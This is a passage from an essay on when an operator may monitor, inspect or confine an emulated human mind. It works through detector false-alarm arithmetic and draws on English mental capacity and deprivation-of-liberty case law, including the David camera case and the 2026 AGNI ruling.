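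An operator makes many such choices and has an interest in the outcome. If finding distress would oblige it to pay for expensive repairs, it may choose a version of the detector that seldom finds any. The operator should settle on a method before looking at the emulation's data, and let somebody else check that method.

The woman's own past would be a better guide than other emulations. When she was well, she could have agreed to rate her mood every evening and let a program store a few narrow measurements. The program could then learn how her bad days differ from her good ones, and staff could test it by counting how often it raised an alarm on days she had called happy. She would have to repeat the exercise every few years, since her brain changes. A serious fault might also alter the patterns the program had learned.

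None of this would answer Mandelbaum's objection about the brain's chemistry, because an emulation that felt nothing could still give the same reports and readings.

### How many alarms would be true

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. In an example with invented figures, a program regularly checks an emulation, and she is in severe distress at 2% of the checks. The program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, somewhat better than the pain signature achieved across the 18 studies.

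In 10,000 checks, she is severely distressed 200 times. The program catches 160 of these and misses 40. At the other 9,800 checks she is not severely distressed, but the program raises an alarm at 5% of them, which is 490. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 25%.

Three alarms in four are false. With the pain signature's own figures, 73% and 92%, only about 16% of alarms would be true.

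A second test can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The figures in the table are for two equally accurate tests, rounded to whole numbers.

| When staff act | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Distress missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 of 200 |
| Two unrelated tests are both positive | 128 | 25 | 84% | 72 of 200 |
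| Either of two unrelated tests is positive | 192 | 956 | 17% | 8 of 200 |
| The first test is positive twice on the same data | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 of 200 |

Requiring both tests to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than a third of the distress. Acting on either test misses very little distress but produces almost a thousand false alarms. Which is better depends on what staff do after an alarm. They can handle many false alarms if each one only prompts a friendly message, but not if each one leads to a full inspection.

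The last row is especially misleading with emulations. When a doctor repeats a scan, some of the random noise changes, so a chance error may disappear. But an operator that reruns the same program on the same stored values will get the same answer every time. A second program may do little better if it was trained on the same reports. If half of the first program's false alarms came from sad films, and the second program repeated all of those, at least 245 false alarms would remain, and no more than about 40% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Asking the emulation, or a friend who saw her that morning, is more likely to expose a mistake because neither answer depends on the detector.

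The reliability of a result also depends on the reason for checking. A silence as long as this woman's is worrying in itself. If 30% of emulations in that situation were severely distressed, 87% of the same program's alarms would be correct, even without a second test. But a clear result would be less reassuring, because about one in twelve of the emulations the program cleared would be severely distressed.

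This favours checking when something seems wrong over monitoring everyone constantly. A detector that would be reasonable to use on the silent woman might do more harm than good if the operator ran it on every contented resident.

### The price of a false alarm

If the program checked her once for each day she lives, it would run 100 times in every day at the office. On the invented figures, with distress at 2% of checks, staff would get about five false alarms a day. Over a month, they would have nearly 150 apparent reasons to look inside her mind when she was not in severe distress.

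How much each false alarm burdens her depends on how they respond. A message asking whether she is all right is a small interruption, though one every three weeks of her life might become tiresome. If they slow her to real time for an hour's conversation, friends who keep running at her usual speed will live through four days without her. A full inspection exposes her marriage and her memories for no reason, and somebody will have to tell her that afterwards. She may begin to hide her ordinary bad moods, for instance by avoiding sad music in case it sets off the program.

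Treatment is the most dangerous response to a false alarm. A patient who gets a painkiller she didn't need may be drowsy until it wears off, but an operator that adjusts an emulation's mood changes a mind that may have had nothing wrong with it. The program may then classify the emulation's new state as healthy, which would make the mistaken treatment appear to have worked.

Staff also get used to false alarms. After fifty of them, they may be slow to answer a real one, and an hour's delay lasts four days for an emulated person in agony.

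The operator can learn a detector's error rates by testing it on emulations who volunteer and can say how they feel. Until someone has done that, running it on an emulation who cannot consent is an experiment on her. By the Act's reasoning, its research rules should then apply, including the duty to stop if she appears to object.

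## Looking for a less intrusive way

Even if volunteers have tested the detector and it works reasonably well, the operator still has to consider whether staff could find out what is wrong with the woman in the flat without reading her. The closest human cases concern cameras in the bedrooms of people who cannot consent to them. Like an inspection, a camera can observe someone who never notices it.

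### What the Act requires of anyone choosing a method

Under the less restrictive principle in section 1(6) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, carers must consider before acting whether they could achieve their purpose as effectively in a way "less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom of action". A carer who has good reason to think a door sensor would fail may choose something more restrictive without trying the sensor first.

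The principle covers a person's rights as well as her freedom of action, and those rights include respect for her private life under Article 8. Putting a camera on a bedroom wall and reading an emulation's states therefore both count as restrictive, even though neither stops anyone from doing anything.

The section compares methods by how well they work and does not mention cost. Gentler methods often cost more because they need people. The operator has to pay someone to visit the emulation, but a program can read her for almost nothing, so the operator will be tempted to conclude that visits are ineffective.

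The official *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* adds that carers should ask whether they need to act at all. They may choose an option that is not the least restrictive if it is in the person's best interests, but it must still achieve the original purpose. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* warns that the Code dates from 2007 and is out of date in significant ways, but the wording of section 1(6) has not changed.

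In one of the Code's examples, a young man called Sunil has epilepsy that makes him fall without warning. A neurologist advises either constant close observation or a protective helmet. Sunil likes company but makes clear that he dislikes being watched too closely, so the staff and his parents agree on the helmet, which also lets him go out. The helmet makes the attacks less dangerous, so nobody has to watch for them. The operator might similarly restart the software that carries the emulation's voice, or make her flat more comfortable, without first finding out exactly what is wrong.

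Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a stricter test for restraint. Restraint means using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or restricting her movement whether or not she resists. The Act's official notes give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and sedating someone for treatment. A carer may restrain a person only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

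On this definition, neither a camera nor an inspection is restraint, though pausing the emulation probably would be. The restraint test is still worth borrowing because section 1(6) only compares methods with one another, so it cannot show whether even the least intrusive effective method goes too far. To judge that, the operator has to weigh the intrusion against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

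### The camera in David's bedroom

In July 2021 Judge Howells, sitting in the Court of Protection in Wrexham, had to decide whether a care home could keep filming a 39-year-old man in his bedroom at night. She gave her judgment aloud and did not publish it. Outsiders know about it because Claire Martin, a clinical psychologist, attended three of the hearings and wrote about them, calling the man David. Martin wrote down as much as she could, but her account is not a transcript. The decision does not bind other courts.

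*Visual Monitoring, Deprivation of Liberty and Human Rights* (Martin, 2021) describes the case of David, who has a severe learning disability, cerebral palsy and epilepsy, with unpredictable seizures every day. After a meeting in April 2019, his care team put a camera in his room so that night staff could watch him on a hand-held monitor. They did not hold a best-interests meeting or consult his family. His parent, who lives abroad and speaks to him every week, learned about the camera a year later. The council approved his confinement in the home that December, but that approval did not cover the camera. The court first gave provisional permission for the camera in March 2020, and the first best-interests meeting about it took place four months later.

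The team feared that David would die suddenly during or after a seizure. Doctors call this sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and its victims are often found in bed. The main risk factor is a type of convulsion called a tonic-clonic seizure.

The second hearing showed that the camera was not providing the constant observation that the doctor who recommended it thought David needed. According to Martin (2021), in *Chaos in court and incompetent decision-making*, the home had two night staff for eight residents, so nobody could watch the screen continuously. The staff also had no plan for measuring whether the camera caught more seizures. Dougall McCorry, an expert neurologist, pointed out that somebody has to observe the patient as well to learn what share of seizures a device detects. The health board had not properly compared the alternatives either, so the judge sent everyone away to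 compare them.

By the final hearing the lead nurse had compared the options in detail. Martin (2021), in *Risk-averse medical decisions, the right to privacy, and best interests*, reports that David had lived in the home for 16 years without a camera and two with one. In those two years he had a single tonic-clonic seizure at night, and it was unclear whether the camera had caught it. The judge found that filming had made no significant difference to the care of his epilepsy. She ordered the home to replace the camera with an audio monitor and to send staff into his room every 30 minutes. The home could also try a mattress alarm, if someone funded it, and look into a wrist monitor. She accepted that listening to him was also an intrusion, but thought it was proportionate.

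Nobody had shown that the new arrangement would work as well as a constantly watched camera. Half-hourly checks would miss a two-minute seizure about 14 times in 15, so the audio monitor would have to do most of the detecting. But the new arrangement only had to match the camera as the home actually used it, often with no one watching. An emulation's operator should also compare methods as they are used in practice, because a full readout that nobody has time to interpret may detect less than a daily conversation.

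### Six hundred years of filming

The court heard several estimates of David's risk. His own doctor put it at 1 in 300 a year. His barrister said that, on both doctors' evidence, David had a better than 99.5% chance of avoiding such a death in any year. But the judge's summary of McCorry's evidence put the risk at one to two in a hundred, and Martin records no period for that figure. The judge concluded that the risk was below 1%.

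It also matters how many of these deaths anyone could prevent. David's barrister cited a report by the charity SUDEP Action as saying that only half were potentially avoidable. The judge first restated this correctly as half being unavoidable, but later described it as monitors picking up only half, which is a different claim. Half is a generous estimate of the share a camera could help prevent, since some avoidable deaths might need different drugs or quicker first aid.

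On the doctor's estimate, the yearly chance that filming would save David's life was at most

1/300 × 1/2 = 1/600.

A home would have to film 600 men like him for a year each, or about 219,000 nights altogether, to prevent one death. If McCorry's figure was a yearly one, the chance was between

1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200 and 2/100 × 1/2 = 1/100,

so it would take 100 to 200 years of filming to prevent one death.

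Still, David's doctor told the court that even a small percentage risk of death was not meaningless, and the risk recurs every year. At 1 in 300 a year, about 12 or 13 men in every hundred would die this way over 40 years, and halving the yearly risk would save about six of them. Many people would accept a camera in return for that reduction in risk.

But without a camera, the home would still have had the audio monitor and the checks. Suppose these prevented three-fifths of the deaths that a camera could prevent (an invented figure). On the doctor's estimate, the camera would then save only one extra life in 1,500 years of filming. An operator should likewise count in favour of an inspection only what gentler methods would have missed.

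The woman's silence may justify more intrusion than David's epilepsy did. Suppose 30% of emulations who go silent are in severe distress, as in the earlier example, and a third of those have a fault that engineers could find with a narrow reading and then repair. One reading in ten would then lead to a repair that ends severe distress. Each reading would take minutes, whereas David's camera monitored him every night.

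### A man who showed no embarrassment

The health board's barrister also argued that David did not have the ordinary experience of privacy, because he was used to having staff around him. He had seen the camera and was not upset by it, though he didn't know what it was for. She asked whether he would find the camera as intrusive as other people would. The lead nurse had written that he did not seem embarrassed when staff walked in on him masturbating.

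David's barrister replied that David's failure to object proved nothing, because he was unable to object. She cited Jackson's statement in the Mr B judgment that lacking capacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. Judge Howells agreed that the health board's argument was unpersuasive. She said that nobody would normally want others to watch such private acts, and that David was entitled to privacy in his room if he could have it safely. The lead nurse had told the court that she would be "mortified" if people watched her all the time.

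The health board was right that distress matters. Filming a man who is terrified of the camera harms him more than filming one who ignores it, and Sunil's dislike of close observation helped to decide his case. But distress can't be the only harm, because a home could then make filming acceptable by hiding the camera.

The health board's argument would permit far too much if applied to emulations. An emulation would never look embarrassed by an inspection, so the operator could read any emulation it liked. The woman in the flat is also easier to judge than David, because while she was well she called the idea of an inspection revolting, whereas his views on privacy were impossible to discover.

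### Cameras that courts and councils accepted

Other decision-makers have accepted cameras in more limited circumstances. In *P, A Patient, v The Northern Health And Social Care Trust*, Mr Justice Rooney (2024) considered the case of a 58-year-old man in Northern Ireland who has a profound intellectual disability and often injures himself. Before he moved into a care home, his sister asked for cameras throughout his apartment. Everyone agreed to a trial with the lounge camera on and the bedroom and bathroom cameras off.

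In April 2024 he suffered serious facial injuries. The home told his family that he had injured himself, but it refused to show them the lounge footage. The Official Solicitor, who acts in court for people who cannot represent themselves, then watched almost seven hours of it. She saw him hurting himself repeatedly while carers a few feet away did nothing. A manager who watched with her noticed staff on their phones. The home's written logs did not match the footage.

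The camera had therefore been useful, mainly by showing what the staff were doing. His sister and the Official Solicitor now wanted the other two switched on, with nobody viewing the footage unless his safety required it. They argued that this restriction would keep the intrusion very limited. Psychologists instructed by the health trust answered that cameras would let people see how staff handled an incident but would not prevent one.

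Rooney found the decision finely balanced. He applied a four-question test that the Supreme Court had set out for interference with human rights:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure be used "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective"?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the effects on the person's rights?

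The third question was critical. The home had since put a team leader in the apartment during his waking hours, started half-hourly checks and arranged unannounced visits by managers. Rooney thought these measures should be able to protect him, and refused for the time being to switch on the bedroom and bathroom cameras. The lounge camera stayed on, and the Official Solicitor gained the right to see its footage.

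That third question is a stricter test than section 1(6). Under section 1(6), an alternative must work as well as the intrusive method to rule it out, whereas under the human rights test a slightly less effective alternative may be enough. The human rights test suits emulations better, because a full reading will nearly always yield a little more information than a gentler method. If operators had to consider only equally effective alternatives, they could use that small advantage to dismiss all the gentler methods.

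The case also suggests that it may be better to monitor the staff than the woman. If the operator suspects that somebody has frightened her into silence, it can check who entered the flat, what they said to her and which of her settings they changed. The company's own logs would record all this, and they reveal much less about her than her neural states do.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)* (2023) concerns a camera that was accepted for one purpose and that a father then used for another. He put it in his disabled son's care-home bedroom after expensive equipment went missing or was damaged in 2013. A best-interests decision the next year let it stay, and for a while he switched it on only occasionally. By 2021 he was reviewing the footage weekly to see whether night staff were making their checks. He later replaced the camera with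 one he could watch live over the internet.

In October 2022 the council had the camera disconnected because it believed the camera's new use breached the rights of the son and the staff. The ombudsman found the council at fault for not making a fresh best-interests decision, but thought the outcome would probably have been the same. The father had good reason to worry, since the ombudsman had also found faults in the night-time care. But the ombudsman preferred other ways of checking on that care, and considered that cameras should not replace the management of carers.

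In that case the monitoring became more intrusive when somebody bought a new model of camera. An operator could make a monitoring program more intrusive by editing one line of its settings, and neither the emulation nor her friends would see any difference. Any change in what a program reads or who receives the results should therefore count as a new method, which the operator has to compare with the alternatives again.

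### Cameras on mental health wards

The largest current dispute about bedroom cameras concerns English mental health wards, where a system called Oxevision uses an infrared camera to measure a patient's pulse and breathing from a distance. About 40% of the NHS trusts that provide inpatient mental health care use it, according to *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026). Many of these patients can make their own decisions, and many are detained under the Mental Health Act, so the legal position differs from David's.

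In April 2026 the health ombudsman partly upheld a complaint against the Essex trust by a patient known as Miss B. Staff had not sought her consent, explained the system adequately or turned the camera off when she asked. The ombudsman found that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. According to Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026), the trust has admitted to a public inquiry that staff relied on patients' "implicit consent". Another former patient told Novara that she had protested and that staff replied she had "no choice".

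The manufacturer says the cameras save lives and let staff check on patients without waking them. It told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm incidents on the Essex wards. A camera that reveals such an incident in time may well prevent a death. But the totals do not show how many of the incidents staff would have discovered anyway, and the same information was missing in David's case.

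Some patients may find a camera less intrusive than having a torch shone through the door all night. Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Easy Read*, a leaflet for patients, offers them a choice between the camera and checks by staff. It explains that the camera works for 15 seconds to measure breathing and pulse, and that staff see only a blurred picture if there is an alert. For a patient who can choose, being offered this choice is better than any official ranking of methods.

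NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, tells providers to define the intended use of a technology when they buy it. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles "vague and disappointing" because they do not oblige trusts to do anything.

Some monitoring technology limits what staff can see, which is a useful idea for operators. The *Brief guide* from the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, describes systems that record clear or blurred clips, and newer ones that use radar and show the patient as a stick person or a dot. Staff checking only whether a patient is in bed don't need to see her face. How much privacy a person loses depends on what the sensor can pick up and on what the system shows, stores and could later be made to show.

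### Ranking the ways to find out

The table ranks the methods available to the woman's operator from least to most intrusive. The order is based on the reasoning in the camera cases, but no court has ranked these methods.

| Method | What staff would learn | What she would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Asking her, or visiting | What she chooses to show | A little peace |
| Noting simple signs of activity | Whether she gets up, eats and turns on the lights | Some privacy about her routine |
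| An alarm that reports only a crossed threshold | That one measure is unusually high or low | Some privacy, and more if the alarm is often wrong |
| Watching her in the flat | Everything she does | The privacy of her bedroom and bathroom |
| Sampled readings | The state of a few regions at intervals | Privacy about whatever those regions reveal |
| Full readings | Potentially everything in her mind | Nearly all her mental privacy |
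| Running and reading a copy | The same, and how she might respond to treatment | The same, with perhaps a second person in distress |

The woman may still be able to answer simple questions even though she cannot follow an explanation of an inspection, just as David can say when he is hungry although he cannot discuss epilepsy. Staff could ask her whether she is cold or in pain, one question at a time, or send the friend who plays cards with her. Unlike a reading, a visit also does her some good.

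Watching her behaviour can be more intrusive than reading part of her brain, depending on how staff do it. The operator draws every room of the flat, so it can look into all of them from any angle, including the bathroom. That would be like David's camera, but with no blind spots. An alarm on a single signal from her brain could easily expose less. Staff should start with signs that reveal little, such as whether the kettle has been on, and look into her rooms only if they have a reason to and those signs are not enough.

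The alarm is the closest match for David's audio monitor. The emergency check for blocked speech could serve as an alarm if the program ran all the time and alerted staff only when a measure crossed a set line. If it also stored her full state in case somebody needed it, the operator would be relying on the argument Rooney heard about footage that nobody would normally watch. That argument has some force, but stored recordings can leak, and people find new reasons to open them.

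Sampling would protect an emulation less than it would protect David. If staff looked in on David for one minute every half hour, they would see nothing of the other 29. But an emulation's long-term memories lie mostly in the strengths of the connections between her simulated cells, which change slowly, so a single complete snapshot would contain her memories of her childhood and her marriage. Sampled readings are less intrusive only if they cover a small part of the brain as well as a short time. The operator should also measure the interval between readings in time as she experiences it.

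Severe distress could still justify a full reading if narrower ones had failed to find the cause and the engineers could explain how they would use the result to help her. Curiosity about what they might find would not be enough.

The operator does not have to try every method. If the narrow check of her speech system is likely to find the fault today, spending a month on gentler methods first would take more than eight years of her time. But before it sees the results, the operator should write down why it skipped each of those methods. Two years later, David's care team could not explain why it had bought a camera within a day.

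The order can also change from person to person, so it is best to ask each emulation which methods it prefers while it is well. Some may find constant visits unbearable and welcome a silent alarm, while others would rather accept any number of visitors than have a program read a single cell.

### Testing on a copy

Inspecting a copy may seem the most considerate option. The engineers could leave the woman alone, start a second emulation from her current state and inspect that one. They could also try ten repairs on ten copies and give her only the repair that worked.

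Reading a copy would not protect the woman's privacy, because it would still reveal what she wanted to keep to herself. The copies may also suffer as she does. If engineers ran ten copies for an hour of office time each to study her distress, the copies could experience 1,000 hours of it between them, or nearly 42 days, while the original lived through about four days.

They would then have to decide what to do with the copies. Aaronson thought that deleting one of several copies might be different from deleting the last. That is more plausible while the copies are still identical than after a hundred hours, when each has had a different treatment and perhaps begun to recover. A copy whose treatment worked might very much want to go on living.

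An operator might instead start a copy from a state saved last month, when she was well, and ask that copy whether to inspect the woman in the flat. The copy would know her extremely well and could give a clear answer. But the copy would be giving her opinion about another person, who has lived through more than eight years since the two diverged. The copy would also have woken to learn that she exists to answer one question, and the operator would owe her a life afterwards. A signed statement from the month before would do nearly as well, without creating another person.

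Engineers can often avoid creating a second subject by copying only the part they suspect is faulty. They could run the speech system by itself, feed it recorded signals and see where the output stops. A few regions that turn intentions into words are probably not a person, but nobody knows how much of a brain it takes to suffer, so engineers have more reason for caution with each region they add. The recordings should come from the speech system alone, since signals from the rest of her brain would again expose her private thoughts to the engineers.

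## Deciding whether the emulation is also confined

Every way of finding out what is wrong with the woman takes away some of her privacy, but none requires keeping her in one place. Suppose the front door of her flat opens onto a street and a small park that she shares with other emulations. When she fell silent, a member of staff locked the door in case she wandered out confused. Six hours later, which is 25 days for her, it is still locked. A good reason to inspect her would not justify the lock, because the lock affects a different right, her right to liberty.

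### Why confinement calls for a stronger procedure

An inspection affects her privacy under Article 8, but the lock may deprive her of her liberty under Article 5, which places much stricter duties on whoever confines her. Article 8 does not expressly require a court, but under Article 5, as Wells (2026) explains in *The Discipline of Reasons*, a detained person must be told the reasons for her detention and can have a court decide speedily whether it is lawful. Wells connects these rules with the old writ that English judges used to test imprisonment, and with the idea that detention needs a legal reason that somebody can state and test.

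The difference makes sense for people. A man who discovers that his carers have read his letters can complain to a solicitor. If they have locked him in, he may be unable to reach anyone, so someone has to come and check on him. This reasoning fits emulations less well. An operator could secretly read everything in the woman's mind while she strolled in the park, and she would be just as unable to complain.

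### HL and the acid test

The present English safeguards go back to the case of HL, an autistic man who could not speak. In 1997 he became agitated at a day centre, and doctors admitted him to Bournewood Hospital. They did not formally detain him, because he never tried to leave, but they would have stopped him if he had. At first they also did not let his carers visit. In *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty without a proper procedure. Parliament responded by adding DoLS to the Act, and they came into force in 2009.

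The Act defines deprivation of liberty only by referring to Article 5, so judges had to work out who needed the safeguards. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a man known as P and two young women known as MIG and MEG, who both seemed happy where they lived. The majority adopted an "acid test" based on words from HL's case. A person who lacked capacity to decide about her living arrangements was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", meaning that it made no difference if the person was content, the place was pleasant or the staff meant well.

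The test was simple, and it covered a great many people. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports that DoLS referrals in England rose more than twentyfold within a decade.

Under this test, practically every emulation that lacked capacity to decide where to live would also count as confined, since the operator can observe everything it does and control everywhere it goes. The test would give the same result for an emulated woman locked in her bedroom and one who spent every day in the park with her friends.

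### The ruling of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. In the case, which lawyers call *AGNI*, the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked whether a minister there could lawfully issue a new code of practice. Under the code, people without capacity could consent to their confinement by showing that they were content with it. The case did not involve a particular resident whose life the judges could examine.

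According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the earlier majority made six mistakes. It let two factors settle the question. It ignored the person's compliance, the kind of place she lived in, the purpose of the restrictions, and limits caused by her own condition. It also assumed that someone without legal capacity could not validly consent to confinement.

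Courts must now look at each person's situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out. Supervision and freedom to leave still matter, but no single factor is decisive. In difficult cases the judge compares the person's situation with that of a prisoner in a cell.

*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) collects the judges' examples. It is a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors so that residents who cannot look after themselves do not wander into the street. It would take something harsher to deprive someone of her liberty when she lives in her own home, as she wishes, such as restraint, medication and seclusion together. The judges thought that neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of her liberty after all, and they left P's case open.

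The judges understood that the 2014 majority had wanted a broad test because anyone who counted as detained got regular reviews and an independent person on her side. But they called the result "too crude in its application" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *The Supreme Court's ruling in AGNI*) and did not accept that a wish to provide safeguards should change the meaning of detention. The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care had argued that the process of authorising confinement itself intruded on contented people and their families.

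### The reaction

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that intervened in the case, said the ruling "sets us back decades" and removes safeguards that history has shown to be vital. The barrister Oliver Lewis objected that the law had changed without any impact assessment or consultation with disabled people. *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the health secretary, quotes both objections.

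The committee expected significantly fewer people to get the safeguards, and more uncertainty about who should get them. It asked how the system would prevent rushed assessments of consent. It also asked how officials would avoid discriminating against disabled people, now that a restriction caused by a person's own impairment is unlikely to count as detention. It wanted answers by 21 August.

The government had published its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, three weeks before the committee wrote. It tells staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. They should look for attempts to leave, refusals of care and sedation that might dull an objection, and consider whether someone is keeping quiet out of fear or to avoid being a burden. If in doubt, they should refer the case to the local authority or the court. This meets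 part of the committee's concern about mistaken consent, but it depends on busy staff noticing a reason for doubt. Mark Stephens, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, thought the ruling might be legally correct but would be significantly harder to apply than the old test.

Others welcomed the change. The directors of adult social services hoped to concentrate resources on the people most in need, and Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *From Cheshire West to AGNI* (2026) calls for protecting people through the whole body of care and human rights law rather than through DoLS alone. A practitioner in the British Institute of Human Rights' *AGNI* replied that DoLS, although flawed, had provided "a fresh pair of eyes", and that many people would now have fewer chances of an independent review.

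Much of this disagreement is about whether the other protections work. In the case of an emulation, nobody has created any yet.

### Whether a virtual flat can confine anyone

The Supreme Court described the liberty that Article 5 protects as physical liberty, including the freedom to go where one pleases. The woman has no physical body, and when she walks to the park, the computer changes the scene it draws but nothing physically moves. A sceptic could therefore compare the locked door to a blocked website, which may restrict someone's life but does not imprison her.

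That comparison is unfair because a man who cannot open a website can still leave the house, whereas the woman has only the rooms and streets that the operator provides. The lock keeps her from her friends, any change of scene and people who might help her, which are much the same things a prisoner loses. This is a good reason to recognise a counterpart to Article 5, although no court has considered one. It would concern the places she can experience, and the location of the servers would matter only if it limited those places.

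Duration is another factor. A care home might lock its front door from 10 pm to 6 am and nobody would find it unusual, but the woman would experience those eight hours as 33 days.

Contact with other people also matters. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes the case of AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. Judge Burrows found that AR's placement did not deprive him of his liberty, although he would never be free to leave and would always need close supervision. AR could treat the place as his own, make friends there and take part in activities outside. But the judge added that limits on seeing friends and family could in some cases turn a home into something closer to a place of detention. If the operator also stopped the woman's friends from visiting or messaging her, the lock would be much harder to defend as ordinary care.

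Judges ask how closely an arrangement resembles ordinary life for someone in the person's circumstances. That is difficult to judge for an emulation, because the first operators will largely decide what emulations regard as ordinary. If all the operators lock their residents in, being locked in will be normal. A better comparison would be how emulations live when they have capacity and a real choice.

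The appearance of the flat should carry little weight. Burrows warned that a highly restrictive regime might escape notice because it had a homely name and no bars or ten-metre fence. An operator can likewise draw a pretty cottage that the emulation cannot leave.

The purpose of the lock counts in its favour if staff are keeping a confused woman from harm, but against it if they are stopping her from moving to a competitor.

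Her attitude to the door is harder to establish. She has pressed "leave me alone" nine times, but that may mean only that she wants no visitors. Trying the handle would be much clearer evidence. An objection can count even if it is mild or made to the wrong person. In *TW v Worcestershire County Council*, the judge noted that TW had repeatedly objected to her care home, though mostly to outsiders rather than to the staff she saw daily. *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reports that he saw this as an important difference from AR's case. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes a woman known as BW, who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. Judge Hilder called her situation the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

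An operator could use inspections to prevent such evidence from appearing. A program could detect that the woman was about to go out and distract her with a phone call or a shower of rain before she reached the door. Staff could then truthfully report that she had not tried to leave, even though the inspection was part of her confinement. The Supreme Court recognised a more ordinary version of this danger when it accepted that carers might overuse or misuse electronic monitoring, and that even a domestic setting can involve a deprivation of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces the passage.

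On these factors, the locked door alone might not be confinement under Article 5, provided the woman could still see her friends and had shown no wish to go out. It probably would be if she tried the door and staff kept it shut, or if they also barred her visitors. Because the case is close, the operator should follow the government's advice on doubtful cases and refer it to somebody else.

### Whose limits keep her in

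The Supreme Court distinguished people who cannot leave because of their own condition. It approved an earlier ruling about SM, a 12-year-old girl with profound disabilities who was under constant supervision. She was physically unable to leave and could not form a wish to, so her carers were not preventing her from doing anything. The state may sometimes have a duty to help a disabled person move about, such as by providing a wheelchair, but the judges treated that as a separate matter.

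An operator could argue that every emulation is in SM's position, because she cannot leave the computer and would stop running if the computer stopped.

This argument conflates an emulation's need for some computer with a need for this operator's computer. She needs a computer to run on, much as a patient with failed lungs needs a ventilator, and nobody imposed that need to confine her. But she does not need this operator's computer if another would do. If the operator refused to move her to a willing host, it could not claim that her need for a computer was what kept her there, just as a hospital that refused to let a ventilated patient transfer elsewhere could not claim that his lungs kept him there.

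The comparison is imperfect because moving an emulation requires the operator to send her full state to the new host, make sure the new copy runs properly and then switch off the old one. A doctor doesn't confine a patient merely by failing to arrange his ambulance. If no other host would take her, or her model could run only on one unusual machine, the operator might owe her help without confining her. But if the operator had designed her file format so that no competitor could use it, the operator would have created the obstacle to her leaving.

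The same applies to limits inside her mind. If a flawed scan left an emulation unable to imagine leaving, her case would resemble SM's, although it would still matter whether engineers could repair the fault. If the operator had removed the idea of leaving because it caused trouble, the limit would be just as firm for her, but the operator would have imposed it. An operator that relies on an innate limit should therefore have to show where it came from and why it remains.

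Pausing her would not avoid the problem either. Kelly and colleagues note that, according to the judgment, a temporarily unconscious person may count as deprived of her liberty if others would stop her from leaving when she woke. The judges gave the example of a prisoner. A paused emulation cannot want to go anywhere, but if she would still be prevented from leaving when she resumed, the operator should count the pause as part of her confinement.

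### Consent without capacity

The woman may be able to consent to living behind a locked door even if she lacks the capacity to decide where to live. Under Article 5, she can consent if she is aware of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances, can express a view about them and shows that she accepts them. She does not have to weigh up the alternatives. MIG and MEG both met this standard because they were evidently happy where they were, and the judges did not think MEG's occasional outbursts changed that.

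Consent can be tacit if a person who understands her situation has a realistic opportunity to object and does not take it. But acquiescence alone may not be enough, and where there is serious doubt about a person's attitude, nobody may infer consent. Garden Court Chambers' *Impact of AGNI* criticises the ruling for leaving it unclear how happiness should be judged and who should judge it.

AR's case shows how demanding a judge may still be about consent. Burrows did not need to decide whether AR consented, but he concluded that AR could not. AR could show what he liked and when he was upset, but there was little evidence that he understood the restrictions on him or the choice between living where he did and living elsewhere. Burrows thought a court should provide Article 5 rights whenever there was serious doubt about consent.

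The woman in the flat cannot follow an explanation of an inspection, but she may know that she lives there and that the door is locked. Staff could open the door to see whether she accepts staying there. If she looked out on several of her days, came back in and shut the door herself, that would be some evidence that she did. Without such evidence, her silence and muddled button presses leave serious doubt, so the operator cannot infer consent.

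Even if she clearly accepted the flat, that would not permit an inspection. Kelly and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court distinguished valid consent in this sense from giving up a Convention right, which requires a free choice, full information and legal capacity. The lower standard for valid consent helps to define confinement and has no bearing on who may read her mind.

The judgment also suggests that when someone cannot express any view, a person with authority to decide in her best interests might sometimes supply one for her. For an emulation, that person must not be the operator, because the operator would then be consenting to confinement it had imposed itself.

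### Contentment that the operator finds or makes

Reading the woman's states to see whether she is content would intrude on her far more than a visit from an assessor. An operator might propose it to settle the doubt, but it would be a strange way to spare her unnecessary safeguards, since the health secretary's complaint was that officials were intruding on happy people.

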